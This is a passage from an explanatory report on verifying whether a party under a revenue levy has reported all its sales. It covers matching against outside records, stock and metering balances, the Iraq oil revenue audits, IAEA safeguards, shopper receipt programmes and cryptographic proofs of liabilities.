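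Matching errors can change the estimates a great deal. A sale may go unmatched because one declaration covers several invoices, or because the importer uses a different company name from the one in the ledger. If 50 of the 100 unmatched sales were in the ledger under other names, there would be 1,950 matches and the estimate of total sales would fall to about 9,744. Errors in 2.5% of the customs list would therefore have reduced the estimated number of missing sales from 500 to 244. The monitor also has to remove entries that are not sales, such as repairs and goods sent to the party's own warehouse abroad.

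The more serious problem is that a party may hide the same sales from both lists. Suppose the company made another 500 sales, left them out of its ledger and smuggled the goods past customs. The three figures don't change, so the formula still gives 10,000. The true total is 10,500, so the estimate includes only half of the missing sales.

If the party knows which list the monitor will use, it can hide sales from the estimate without smuggling anything. Suppose it reports every sale that passes through customs and hides 500 domestic ones. All 2,000 customs entries then match, and the formula gives 9,500, the number in the ledger. The estimate can also be too high. If the party hides only exports, and the 100 unmatched sales are the only ones missing, the true total is 9,600 and the formula gives 400 too many.

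A third list can reveal a problem with the estimate. If a carrier's records contain 3,000 sales and the ledger has 2,700 of them, the same calculation gives about 10,556 sales, well above the estimate from customs. The ledger must then be omitting different shares of different kinds of sale, and the monitor can check what the carrier's unmatched deliveries have in common. But adding lists cannot reveal sales that are on none of them. The monitor should report the sales it has found separately from the estimate, and say which kinds of sale no outside list covers.

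### Misreporting with and without outside reports

Tax authorities have the most experience matching reports on a large scale. Many countries use third-party reporting, which requires employers and banks to report what they paid each taxpayer. The tax authority then compares these reports with the taxpayer's return. Unlike a confirmation, this doesn't depend on the authority knowing whom to ask, because every employer and bank must report.

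The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency, has found far less misreporting where outsiders must also report the income. According to its *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024), taxpayers misreported about 1% of income when outsiders reported most of it and withheld tax from it, as employers do with wages. The rate was 6% for income with substantial outside reporting but no withholding, and 55% for income with little or no outside reporting, such as profits from running one's own business. Most monitors cannot have buyers withhold money, so the 6% and 55% rates are the better comparison for them.

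These percentages come from IRS audits of 2014–2016 tax returns. The IRS divided taxpayers into groups and audited a random sample from each. Because examiners miss some income, it then adjusted the results with a statistical model. The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, also describes this practice. The 55% is therefore partly an estimate of income that no examiner found. The IRS publishes no margins of error, and its *Tax Gap Projections Methodology* (2024) acknowledges that its small samples of very rich taxpayers may miss a few very large cases.

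The figures for 2022 are not a new measurement. The IRS assumed that taxpayers behaved as they had in 2014–2016 and scaled the old results up to the income they reported in 2022. On that basis, it projected that individuals had understated their tax by $381 billion. Income with little or no outside reporting accounts for $179 billion of this, or 47%, as CRFB's *IRS Estimates a $606 Billion Tax Gap for 2022* points out. (The CRFB is the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a research group in Washington.)

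The 2022 figure was still the latest on 17 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* (2026). Barry Johnson, who headed the IRS's research office when it produced the projections, writes in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that the agency had scheduled an update for autumn 2025, covering tax year 2023. Bell's *IRS delays release of latest Tax Gap amount* (September 2026) cites a New York Times report that the Trump administration had held up the update. Even if it appears, it will add little new information about outside reporting unless the IRS has included more recent audits.

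The 55% is the share of business owners' profit that the IRS estimates is misreported, not the share of sales that businesses hide. An invented expense therefore counts the same as an omitted sale. A trader with sales of $100,000 and costs of $80,000 can hide 55% of the profit by leaving out $11,000 of sales. The breakdown by outside reporting covers only individuals. For large corporations, the IRS relies on audits from 2005–2011 and makes no adjustment for what examiners missed.

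The rates also don't prove that outside reporting makes people report honestly, because employees and business owners differ in other ways. A business owner has more chances to take cash and to make honest mistakes, and has to work out deductible costs. If the government required third-party reports on the owner's sales, misreporting might fall, but there is no reason to expect it to fall all the way to 6%. Owners might also respond by claiming higher costs.

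### Audit experiments in Denmark and Chile

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment in Denmark that gave better evidence about cause by choosing at random whom to audit. It used a representative sample of more than 40,000 people who filed income tax returns. The tax authority thoroughly audited half of them and none of the others. The following year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves.

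Tax audits in Denmark found almost no evasion on income that third parties also reported. *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, gives evasion rates of 0.2% to 0.9% for these categories of income. Evasion was substantial on income that only the taxpayer reported, but overall evasion was modest because third parties reported most income.

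The random part of the experiment supports this. Both the earlier audits and the threatening letters changed how much self-reported income people declared, but neither affected declarations of income that third parties reported. If people had been hiding much of their third-party-reported income, the threat of an audit should have led some of them to declare it. Kleven and colleagues conclude that the difference between the two kinds of income can explain their results. They also found that higher tax rates slightly increased evasion on self-reported income.

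This is stronger evidence than the IRS comparison, although the researchers randomised audits and letters, not third-party reporting. The experiment shows how audits and threats affected each kind of income, but not directly what would happen if a government started requiring outside reports on income that had none. The subjects were also individual taxpayers, most of whom have less money and expert help for hiding income than a large company does.

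*No Taxation without Information* (Dina Pomeranz, 2015) reports two randomised experiments on VAT involving more than 400,000 firms in Chile. Under VAT, a firm pays tax on its sales and claims back the tax on its purchases, so a business buyer wants an invoice from its supplier. This creates a record of sales between firms. A shopper can't claim the tax back and has little use for a receipt, which is why some governments reward consumers who ask for one.

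In the first experiment, the tax authority sent letters to randomly selected firms warning them of closer scrutiny. The letters had less effect on reported sales between firms, where the buyer also had a record, than on reported sales to consumers. In the second, the authority told randomly selected firms suspected of evasion that it was going to audit them. Their suppliers then paid more VAT, but their customers did not. This is probably because a firm expecting an audit wants proper invoices for its purchases, and a supplier that has issued an invoice takes a risk if it doesn't report the sale.

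Pomeranz's results are more relevant to a monitor because they concern sales between businesses. But Pomeranz, like the researchers in Denmark, randomised the threat of enforcement, not the existence of a second record. Together, the experiments make it likely that people hide less when they know someone else has reported the transaction, though a monitor can't use them to estimate how large the effect would be for an AI or mining company.

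The same results suggest that the two-list estimate may be too low. If sellers report honestly where outsiders also keep records and cheat where they don't, they will leave a smaller share of customs-recorded sales out of their reports than of other sales. If the monitor announces that it will check customs data, this may discourage the party from hiding exports, but the party will also learn that domestic sales are safer to hide. The monitor can reduce this problem by saying that it will use outside records but not which ones.

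### Collusion between buyer and seller

All of these methods are weaker if the buyer helps to hide the sale, which depends partly on what the buyer would lose. With VAT at 20%, hiding a $100,000 sale saves the seller $20,000, but a business buyer loses a $20,000 refund because it has no invoice to support the claim, so there is no overall gain for them to split. A levy on the seller's revenue gives the buyer no refund to lose. Hiding the same sale saves the seller $15,000, and it can offer the buyer half of that as a discount. The Chilean results may therefore overstate how willing buyers would be to expose a seller who owes a levy.

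A buyer may still want an invoice so that it can deduct the purchase from its taxable profit. At a tax rate of 25%, losing the deduction on $100,000 would cost it $25,000, more than the seller saves on the levy. But the seller may be able to cover the buyer's loss if it also hides the sale from its own profits tax. And a buyer that pays no tax on its profits, perhaps because it is making losses, doesn't need an invoice for this purpose.

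The buyer can also keep the invoice, claim its deduction, and not mention the purchase to the monitor. The tax authority then has a record that contradicts the buyer's answer, so the monitor should try to get the buyer's tax claims as well as its reply. If the buyer omits the purchase from both, it gives up the deduction. More generally, a record is more trustworthy if the buyer made it to get something it wanted, such as a tax refund or an insurance payout, than if it did so only because the monitor asked.

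Collusion over the price is harder to detect. A buyer that pays part of the price to the seller's affiliate as a consulting fee may be able to deduct both the fee and the invoiced amount. An importer may prefer the lower invoice price, since it often pays customs duty on the declared value. The customs record would then repeat the false figure. The monitor should ask the buyer for everything it paid to the whole group, whatever the payments were called, and compare the answer with the affiliate's bank receipts. The PCAOB suggests that auditors consider confirming the terms of unusual transactions, including side agreements, where they see a significant risk.

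The monitor also has to consider who answers the letter. The PCAOB tells auditors to take account of what they know about a respondent's motives and independence. An affiliate of the seller is a poor source, and so is a purchasing manager who may have taken a bribe. A large buyer's accounts department is usually better, especially if the buyer's auditors will check the same purchases. A seller can fairly easily arrange a secret deal with one trusted distributor, but secrecy is harder if it sells 500 hidden units to 500 separate companies, because any one of them can reveal the sales.

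## Reconciling sales with stock, production and meters

A buyer and seller who agree to hide a sale can keep it out of both sets of books and settle through an account the monitor doesn't know about. But the seller still has to get the goods from somewhere. If the monitor knows how many units the seller started with, how many came in and how many remain, it can calculate how many left without finding a document for any of them.

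### The stock balance

The calculation is called a stock balance:

units that left = opening stock + units received − closing stock − losses

Suppose the company in the example had 1,000 units in its warehouses on 1 January and received another 10,200 from its supplier during the year. It scrapped 150 of them and had 1,050 left on 31 December. So:

1,000 + 10,200 − 1,050 − 150 = 10,000

The ledger contains 9,500 sales, so 500 units left the business without a recorded sale. The monitor would get the same answer if the party had destroyed every dispatch note for those units.

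The 500 units may not all be sales. As with unmatched warranty registrations, the monitor has to rule out other explanations, such as theft. It also has to count returned goods as units received if they go back on the shelf. If it omits 100 of these returns, its count of units that left stock will be 100 too low, which could conceal 100 unreported sales.

The balance must cover every place where the party keeps stock, including logistics firms' warehouses and the premises of distributors that hold goods they haven't bought. Otherwise the party can move units to a place outside the balance and sell them from there. Because the balance covers only units, it can't reveal an understated price.

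### How large a gap has to be

Counts and meter readings are never perfect, so an honest party will also show a gap in most years. The standard error is a measure of how far the calculated total typically strays from the true one. If the errors in the four figures are independent, the monitor combines them by squaring each, adding the squares and taking the square root. With standard errors of 60 units in each stock count, 40 in the receipts and 35 in the losses, the result is:

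√(60² + 60² + 40² + 35²) ≈ 100 units

The gap of 500 is then five times the standard error. Measurement error alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a million years of honest reporting, so the monitor has strong evidence that units are missing. Probably between about 300 and 700 are missing.

If the standard error is 300 units, the same gap is much weaker evidence. An honest party would show a shortfall of 500 or more about one year in twenty, so a monitor that checked twenty honest companies each year would, on average, wrongly suspect one of them. The data would also be consistent with anywhere from zero to nearly 1,100 missing units.

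The monitor can also work out in advance how precise the balance has to be. If it wants a 95% chance of noticing when 500 units are missing, and accepts a 5% chance of suspecting an honest party, the standard error can be no more than about 150 units (500 divided by 3.3), or 1.5% of what the company ships in a year.

Products with serial numbers can easily meet that standard. If the monitor can match each unit received to a unit sold, scrapped or still on the shelf, the error is close to zero and even ten missing units need an explanation. Oil, grain and ore are harder to account for because someone has to measure them, and the measurement error grows with the quantity. A 1% error is 100 units for this company but 10,000 units for a company a hundred times larger, so the larger company could hide the same 500 units without visibly affecting its balance.

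These calculations assume that errors are as likely to be high as low, but a faulty meter may always err in the same direction. If the company measured its receipts with a device that read 1% low, the balance would miss 102 units every year, or 1,020 over ten years. Random errors of 100 units a year would partly cancel and add up to about 316 over the same period. The reporting party has a motive to leave a low-reading meter uncorrected, so someone else should calibrate it.

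### Four figures the party can falsify

To hide the 500 sales, the party has to make the balance come to 9,500. It can do this by understating opening stock as 500 or receipts as 9,700, or by overstating closing stock as 1,550 or scrap as 650. It can also split the 500 units across all four figures, changing each by 125, so that no single figure looks odd.

The monitor can check closing stock by counting it. It should visit all the warehouses on the same unannounced day, because the party could otherwise truck the same units from one to the next. It needs to open some boxes and record serial numbers, and it should ask who owns the goods, since a party that is 500 units short can borrow them for the day. If the count takes place on 15 December, the monitor must add receipts and subtract dispatches for the rest of the month to work out closing stock, so it still relies on the party's own records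 for those two weeks.

Opening stock is last year's closing stock, so a monitor that counted stock last December already has the figure. In its first year, the monitor has no such count and has to accept a wider margin of error. After that, the party finds it harder to keep up a false stock figure. If it hides 500 sales this year by overstating closing stock by 500 units, it starts next year with 500 units that don't exist. It must then overstate next year's closing stock by 500 to keep those sales hidden, or by 1,000 if it hides another 500 sales, and one proper count will expose the whole amount.

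To check how much stock the party received, the monitor should ask the supplier directly how many units it delivered. The supplier wants to be paid for every unit and, unless it belongs to the same group as its customer, usually gains nothing when the customer avoids the levy. The monitor also needs to know about every supplier, because if a party buys 500 units from a second source and sells them all without recording either transaction, its records will still balance. Import records and suppliers' customer lists can help, but they may not cover a small reseller.

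Scrap is the easiest figure to inflate because the goods no longer exist. The monitor can require the party to keep damaged units for inspection, or compare the claim with what a scrap dealer paid. The monitor should also ask questions if the scrap rate jumps from 1.5% of receipts to more than 6%, as it would if the party claimed 650 units.

### Estimating sales from inputs and margins

A manufacturer may have poor records of finished goods but good records of what it bought to make them. If each unit contains one power supply, and the company bought and used 10,150, it made at most 10,150 units. If assembly normally ruins 1.5% of the power supplies, the company made about 10,000 units. A monitor can be fairly confident in this kind of estimate when the product has a fixed recipe and the supplier of the part is independent.

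Electricity use gives a rougher estimate. Suppose the factory's meter shows 21,000 megawatt-hours for the year, of which about 1,000 went to lighting and offices, and each unit takes about 2 megawatt-hours to make. That again gives 10,000 units. But if the figure of 2 megawatt-hours has a standard error of 5%, the estimate has a standard error of 500 units, which is as large as the gap the monitor is looking for. The monitor could detect a factory hiding half its output this way, but not one hiding a twentieth. Compute accounting, which compares the declared uses of AI chips with the work the chips could have done, relies on similar estimates, as does any attempt to reconcile chip production with chip sales.

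Tax examiners often work from costs instead, particularly in shops and restaurants. They take what the business paid for its goods and add the usual markup to estimate what it must have sold them for. If the company in the example spent $600 million on the units it sold, and businesses like it keep 40% of sales revenue after paying for the goods, its expected sales are:

$600m ÷ (1 − 0.40) = $1,000m

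The company reported $950 million, which implies a margin of 36.8% instead of 40%. Each percentage point of error in the assumed margin moves expected sales by about $17 million. To apply the same standard as before, the monitor would need to know the true margin to within a standard error of about 0.9 points, and few industries have margins that uniform. A company that honestly cut its prices by 5% would have the same accounts, so the monitor should check the contracts before treating a low margin as a sign of hidden sales.

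A normal margin does not prove that the party reported all its revenue. If the party also keeps the purchase of the 500 units out of its books, its recorded costs fall to $570 million and its margin returns to 40%. The monitor can avoid being misled only by getting the purchase records from the suppliers. Margins are therefore most useful for deciding where to look, for example when one branch's margin is five points lower than the others' even though it sells the same goods at the same prices.

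### The Development Fund for Iraq

In Iraq after the American-led invasion of 2003, auditors could trace the money from oil exports but could not draw up a balance for the oil itself. A UN Security Council resolution required the country to pay the proceeds of all its exports of oil, oil products and natural gas into the Development Fund for Iraq, which was set up in May 2003. The Coalition Provisional Authority (CPA), which governed Iraq during the occupation, controlled the fund until it handed power to an Iraqi government on 28 June 2004.

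The monitor was the International Advisory and Monitoring Board, with members from the UN, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the Arab Fund for Economic and Social Development. It approved the auditors and reviewed their work, much as a company's audit committee does, but it did not sell the oil or hold the money. The State Oil Marketing Organization (SOMO), part of Iraq's oil ministry, arranged and invoiced every official export.

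The money was fairly easy to follow. Buyers paid into an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York about 30 days after loading. Of each payment, 95% then went to the Development Fund for Iraq and 5% to a UN compensation fund set up after Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. According to the Development Fund's *Statement of Cash Receipts and Payments* (2004), official exports from 22 May to the end of 2003 came to 198.2 million barrels, worth $5,076.6 million. Buyers paid $3,922.4 million of this in 2003 and the remaining $1,154.2 million in early 2004. After the 5% deduction, the Development Fund received $3,726.3 million of the 2003 payments.

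KPMG, which the International Advisory and Monitoring Board (IAMB) approved as auditor in March 2004, concluded that the fund had properly accounted for all *known* oil proceeds. But it qualified its opinion because controls over oil extraction were weak and meters were lacking. In its *Statement by IAMB*, published with KPMG's first reports in July 2004, the board concluded that controls were too weak to give reasonable assurance that the record of export sales was complete.

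The two findings are consistent because the New York account showed every payment that arrived, but not oil sold outside SOMO. The CPA believed that smugglers had taken oil out of the country, especially in the first months after the fighting, but it could not estimate how much. To do that, it would have needed a balance like the one for the company's warehouse, comparing oil extracted with exports, domestic use, losses and changes in storage, but nobody had measured how much oil was extracted.

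The board had warned the CPA about this in March 2004, before the first audit was finished. It recommended installing meters to the oil industry's usual standard and ending Iraq's oil barter, and it asked for a special audit of contracts that the CPA had awarded from the fund without competition. Iraq was exchanging fuel oil and crude for electricity and lighter fuels from Syria, and SOMO recorded $120.9 million of barter in 2003. Barter affected the completeness of revenue because the deals produced no cash and so never appeared in the fund's accounts. The board also found it hard to tell whether Iraq had received fair value.

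SOMO also put some of the cash in the wrong accounts. In the first half of 2004, it deposited about $20 million from oil exports in an Iraqi bank account that it controlled. In 2006, it kept $638.2 million from exports of oil products in its own accounts. Ernst & Young, the auditor for that year, calculated in the Development Fund for Iraq's *Statement of Cash Receipts and Payments* that this made the fund's receipts $606.3 million too low, which is 95% of the amount SOMO kept. The auditor could calculate the shortfall to the nearest thousand dollars because SOMO had recorded the sales, but it could not put a figure on the oil that had left without a record.

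Ernst & Young stated that it could not rely on the oil industry's controls and did not have enough information to test completeness further. Its opinion that the accounts were otherwise fair applied only to the "recorded cash receipts and payments". Readers who missed the word "recorded" could easily have thought the audit gave more assurance than it did.

### Seven years of installing meters

The CPA told the board in June 2004 that security and technical problems had delayed the metering contract, although it had set money aside. The occupation ended that month with no meters installed, according to Revenue Watch's *Audit Finds More Irregularities and Mismanagement of Iraq's Revenues* (2004). UN News' *Board overseeing Iraq oil revenues briefs Security Council* reports that Jean-Pierre Halbwachs, the UN official who chaired the board, expected the problem to take more than a year to solve.

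KPMG could not reconcile some quantities of exported oil in its audit for the second half of 2004. UN News' *Monitoring board receives final audit reports of Iraqi oil exports* describes these discrepancies as a sign of weak control and possible misappropriation. Halbwachs could not announce until December 2005 that Iraq had reached an agreement with an American company to start installing meters (RFE/RL, 2005).

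The export terminals got new meters first. Reuters' *Meter's are replaced at Iraq's main oil terminal in Basra* reports that the American engineering firm Parsons was fitting twelve turbine meters there, and that another company was due to check and certify them. According to Iraq Oil Report's *Int'l audit of Iraq's oil revenues show more to be done*, the board listed the terminal meters among improvements against smuggling, along with a cut in the fuel subsidy. The cut probably helped because smugglers had less to gain from buying cheap fuel in Iraq and selling it abroad.

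Metering progressed more slowly inland. The auditors of the 2008 accounts still qualified their opinion, and the Development Fund for Iraq's *Statements of Cash Receipts and Payments* for that year describe progress on metering as slow. The United Nations' *Crucial Elements of New Export-Revenue Mechanism for Iraq Still Lacking* (2010) reports that Jun Yamazaki, then the UN's Controller, told the Security Council in July 2010 that the delay was holding up a calculation of how much oil was subject to the 5% contribution. Much like the company with its levy, Iraq owed a percentage of its sales, and nobody could be sure how much revenue that percentage applied to.

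Reports from the following months give two different figures for progress on the meters. At the UN Security Council's *6418th meeting* (2010) in November, Yamazaki cited the Iraqi government's figure that it had installed about 51% of the planned meters by 30 September. MEED's *Iraq falls behind on oil metering goals* (2011) reports that in May 2011 the board put the share installed and calibrated by the end of 2010 at 39%. According to Iraq Business News' *Iraq Lags on Oil Metering*, the 39% was a share of the full plan, which ran to 2012, while the 51% was a share of the work due in 2009 and 2010.

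PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), which audited the fund for 2010, also reviewed the metering and found that auditors could verify the quantities loaded onto ships, but not the quantities extracted, pumped to the terminals or used within Iraq. Iraq Business News adds that staff were not using the installed meters properly or comparing one meter with another. Comparing the meters at each end of a pipeline reveals any oil that disappears in between, which a single meter can't do. PwC recommended that an independent technical expert check the completed system.

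How much this weakened the accounts depends on the route the oil took. The fund was owed money only on exports, and most exports left by sea, so meters at the ports covered most of the revenue base. They did not cover oil that thieves tapped from a pipeline or trucked across the border. People later disputed even the port measurements. *Iraq's oil ministry fails to counter reputation damage*, an opinion column in Gulf News, criticises officials for preferring to measure ullage, the empty space left in a ship's tanks, rather than use the meters. It also repeats a politician's claim to have documents showing corruption in the measured quantities, but this is not an audit finding.

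Iraq exported 694.8 million barrels in 2010, according to MEED, and SOMO reported sales of $52.2 billion in the Development Fund for Iraq's *Financial Statements* for that year. A 1% error in measuring the volume would be about 7 million barrels, worth roughly $520 million. Even a complete set of good meters could therefore have left a large amount of smuggling undetected.

Iraq also began to compare its figures with those of the companies and agencies that received the oil. For 2009, IEITI, the Iraqi branch of an international initiative for publishing oil and mining revenues, compared SOMO's reported sales of $41.2 billion with the $40.2 billion reported by its buyers, and explained the difference. This was useful evidence about the buyers SOMO listed, but it could miss sales to anyone else. A check on domestic use was less successful. Iraq's oil companies reported supplying 25.9 million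 barrels of crude to power-generation directorates in 2011, but only one of the six directorates reported what it had received. Without figures from the other five, someone could have diverted oil and recorded it as fuel for power stations.

The UN board's mandate was due to end on 1 July 2011, when an Iraqi committee would take over its work. The metering plan was still unfinished, more than seven years after the board had asked for it. Similar questions remain about Iraq's revenues. For January to September 2026, a research group called Eco Iraq estimated exports at $37.4 billion but central bank deposits at $33.5 billion, according to Shafaq News' *Iraq oil sales exceed 533M barrels in 2026* (2026). Buyers who had not yet paid for September's cargoes could account for some or all of the gap, so the gap alone is not evidence of missing money.

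### Correct and complete declarations in nuclear safeguards

Nuclear inspectors had learned a similar lesson in Iraq twelve years before the invasion. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Under the standard agreement for countries that have renounced nuclear weapons, a government declares all its nuclear material and the agency verifies the declaration. For each part of a plant, the operator draws up a balance, and inspectors check it with their own measurements:

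material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − closing stock − shipments and measured losses

Material unaccounted for is the stock balance minus the recorded shipments. For the company in the example, it would be 500 units. As with the company, some discrepancy is normal, because plants measure liquids and powders imperfectly and some material sticks to the inside of pipes. Inspectors compare the amount with its standard error before treating it as a sign of diversion.

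The method works less well at very large plants. The IAEA uses 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount from which a country could make a first bomb. If a plant separates 8,000 kilograms a year from spent fuel and the standard error is 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, ten times that amount. The agency therefore draws up balances more often and adds cameras and seals, so it does not depend on the arithmetic alone. A revenue monitor can likewise seal a warehouse storeroom between counts.

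These checks cannot detect material that was never included in the balance. Before 1991, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear material, most of it at a research centre called Tuwaitha, and reported no diversion. Like auditors vouching a ledger, they were checking only what had been recorded. After the Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers from the Security Council found a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Part of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that the earlier inspectors had not visited.

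The IAEA has since distinguished between a *correct* declaration, in which everything declared is accurate, and a *complete* one, which leaves nothing out. The standard agreement already covered all of a country's nuclear material, so the agency could argue that it had always been entitled to check both. In practice it had mostly checked that declarations were correct. In 1992 its governing board confirmed that the agency could demand special inspections at undeclared sites, and the agency began to look for signs of undeclared material as well as checking what governments had declared.

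Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency now wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories examine the dust for uranium or plutonium particles that don't fit the declared activities. Analysts study satellite images, trade records and information from other governments. In 1997 the agency's board also approved a model for an additional protocol, a voluntary agreement under which countries report much more, including uranium mines, certain research and exports of specialised equipment. The protocol also gives inspectors access to more places, often at 24 hours' notice.

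An early test came in 1992, when North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. The IAEA's analysis of samples indicated that it had separated plutonium several times over a number of years, which suggested that there was more than North Korea had declared. The inspectors could not determine how much more, and North Korea refused them access to two sites that might have helped them find out.

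The agency's annual conclusion about a country depends on how much it was able to check. If the country has only the standard agreement, the agency normally concludes that *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful use. It can conclude that *all* nuclear material remained in peaceful use only if an additional protocol is in force and the agency's evaluation has found no sign of undeclared material or activities. This broader conclusion is still a judgement, and its reliability depends on how well the agency searched.

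A revenue monitor usually has fewer powers than the IAEA, which works under treaties and can call on its member governments' resources. Yet the IAEA has still missed things. In 2007 Israel destroyed a building in the Syrian desert that the agency later judged very likely to have been an undeclared reactor. Syria had no additional protocol, and inspectors had never visited the site.

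## Receipts that customers can check

Every sale has a customer who knows about it, which gives a monitor looking for hidden sales an advantage over the nuclear inspectors who could not check a Syrian building they had never heard of. If each sale leaves a record that the seller can't later remove unnoticed, and customers can check whether the seller counted their purchases, the monitor doesn't have to find every missing sale itself. Governments have tried this with shoppers, and cryptographers have designed a version for companies that want to keep individual customers' figures private.

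### Fiscal cash registers

Many governments require shops to use fiscal cash registers, which are tills designed to stop a shop from changing its records undetected. At each sale, the register numbers the receipt, adds the time and saves the entry in protected memory. Some registers also sign the entry, using a secret key inside the device to calculate a code from the sale's details and the previous entry's code. If the shop later deletes or changes an entry, an inspector can see where the codes stop matching. Under real-time reporting, the register or invoicing software also sends each record to the tax authority at the moment of sale, so the authority has a copy before the shop can alter its own.

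Both systems protect only the sales that someone enters. As with invoice numbers, a sale that staff never enter leaves no gap.

The Brazilian state of São Paulo had this problem before it started the anti-evasion programme studied in *Consumers as Tax Auditors* (Naritomi, 2019). According to Naritomi, machines that printed a time and serial code on each receipt were already widespread there in the early 2000s. Yet in a 2003 survey, registered Brazilian firms estimated on average that a typical firm in their line of business hid 20–30% of its sales from the tax authority. In 2007 the state's finance secretary estimated that São Paulo's retailers hid about 60% of theirs. These are rough guesses, and the secretary was promoting a new policy, but they suggest that a lot of revenue went unreported despite the machines.

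Better data doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. In *Revenue consequences of VAT misreporting in Kenya*, Otindo, Muguchu and Sørensen (2026) used records of transactions between firms from 2016 to 2023 and found widespread under-reporting of VAT, despite sustained administrative reform over that period.

### Paying shoppers to ask for receipts

In October 2007, São Paulo introduced Nota Fiscal Paulista, a programme meant to give shoppers a reason to want receipts, as business buyers already have under VAT. Shoppers could give the cashier their taxpayer number, and shops had to send all their receipts to the tax authority every month. Shoppers could then log in to see which of their purchases a shop had reported, and for how much. The amount mattered because Brazilian shops commonly evaded tax by issuing a "half-receipt" for less than the real price.

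Shoppers who gave their number shared a rebate of 30% of the VAT that the shop paid that month, worth about 1% of the purchase price on average. From December 2008 they also received a lottery ticket for every $50 they spent. They could complain online if a purchase was missing or wrong.

Naritomi compared retailers, which sell mostly to shoppers, with wholesalers, which sell mostly to other firms and so were less affected by the programme. Her data covered about 606,000 firms from 2004 to 2011. The two groups' reported sales moved closely together before the programme, but retailers' reported sales grew faster afterwards. She estimates that the programme raised retailers' reported revenue by an average of 21% over the next four years. The true effect may be larger, because some wholesalers also sold to shoppers or supplied retailers that had begun to report more honestly.

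Retailers also claimed more expenses, but not enough to cancel out the extra sales. In sectors where Naritomi could measure tax well, the amount due rose by 25.9%. The state gave back 33% of the tax in rebates and prizes, on the 40% of sales for which shoppers had given their number. Compared with the tax it would otherwise have collected, it was left with:

1.259 × (1 − 0.33 × 0.40) ≈ 1.093

This is a gain of 9.3% before subtracting the cost of running the programme. No official figure exists for that cost. The calculation assumes that shoppers collect all their rewards, but by 2011 they had left half unclaimed, which would raise the gain to 17.6%.

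The study was not a randomised experiment, so the 21% estimate assumes that retailers' and wholesalers' reported revenue would have kept moving together without the programme. A national business survey supports this assumption, since it shows no similar split in the two groups' actual sales. The effect of the rewards is harder to separate from that of monthly reporting, which started at about the same time. Naritomi argues that reporting alone should have changed little, because a shop could send only the receipts already in its official books. That is plausible, but her comparison measures the combined effect of the rewards and the reporting.

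Her data on complaints give more direct evidence that customers affected what firms reported. Only about 1% of people with online accounts, or about 135,000 people, filed complaints, but their 1.15 million complaints covered roughly a fifth of firms. After receiving its first complaint, a firm issued 7% more receipts and reported 3% more revenue, compared with similar firms that had not yet received one.

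The programme had more effect in sectors with many customers and small purchases. To keep hiding its sales, a shop there would have to offer discounts to many people and hope that none of them reported it. Naritomi cannot tell how much of the effect came from the trouble of arranging those deals and how much from the fear of complaints.

Unlike a corner shop, the company in the example could easily outbid the reward. A 1% reward would give the buyer of a $100,000 unit $1,000, and the company could offer more out of the levy it saves by not reporting the sale. A monitor that wants to copy São Paulo's programme therefore has to consider how much the seller can pay buyers to stay silent, as well as how much the reward costs.

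### Adding up the sales in a tree

Cryptographers developed their version of the customer check for cryptocurrency exchanges, which hold customers' coins much as a bank holds deposits. An exchange that has lost some of them can appear solvent by leaving some customers out of the list of people it owes. This was a serious concern after the collapse of Mt. Gox, then the largest exchange, which lost more than $450 million of its customers' assets (Dagher, Bünz and colleagues, *Provisions*, 2015). In 2014 Gregory Maxwell, a Bitcoin developer, proposed a "proof of liabilities", which lets each customer check that the exchange has counted its debt to them.

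A party that owes a levy has the same motive to understate a total, so the method can also be used for sales. *Distributed Auditing Proofs of Liabilities* (Chalkias, Lewi and colleagues, 2020) suggests revenue reports for tax audits as one application of its scheme, DAPOL, but describes no trial of this use.

Suppose customers A, B, C and D spent $100,000, $300,000, $200,000 and $400,000. For each purchase, the seller calculates a hash from the customer's identity, the amount and a random number that it shares only with that customer. This commits the seller to the amount, because changing it would change the hash. The random number prevents other people from identifying the customer by trying likely names. The seller then adds the amounts in pairs:

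A + B = $400,000

C + D = $600,000

All four = $1,000,000

At each addition, the seller also calculates a new hash from the two amounts and the two hashes it is combining. The top of the tree, called the root, has one amount and one hash, and the seller publishes both.

The seller can prove to B that its purchase is in the total by sending it a proof of inclusion, which consists of B's random number, A's amount and hash, and the combined amount and hash for C and D. B calculates its own hash, adds its $300,000 to A's $100,000, then adds the other $600,000, recalculating the hash each time. If B arrives at the published root, the seller has counted its purchase. B needs only one entry from each level of the tree, so a proof for 10,000 sales would contain about 14 entries.

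If the seller leaves out D, the total falls to $600,000 and the seller saves $60,000 on a 15% levy. The proofs for A, B and C still work, so D is the only customer who can discover the omission, by asking for a proof that the seller can't provide.

A small design mistake can defeat the check. In Maxwell's original tree, the seller hashed the sum of each pair of amounts instead of the two separate amounts, and Hu, Zhang and Guo (2018) showed in *Breaking the Binding* that this was not secure. For example, the seller could enter $300,000 as the combined total for A and B, then tell A that B had spent $200,000 and tell B that A had spent nothing. Both customers' figures would add up to $300,000, and all four customers would find their purchases in a published total of only $900,000. Hashing the two amounts separately prevents this because the seller can no longer give A and B different figures.

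### Negative entries, private amounts and a single total

The seller could also invent a customer with purchases of −$400,000. Every real customer would find the correct amount in the tree, but the total would be $400,000 too low. Customers might not notice this, because most of them see only combined amounts, in which a large positive amount can hide a negative one. Someone has to check that no entry is below zero.

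If the monitor can see the full list, it can check the total itself. Chalkias and colleagues describe an audit of Iconomi, a cryptocurrency company, in which the auditor received every balance and hash but no customer details. The auditor checked for negative balances and recalculated the sums. When an auditor does the addition, the tree can consist of hashes alone, so customers can confirm that they are included without learning what anyone else spent.

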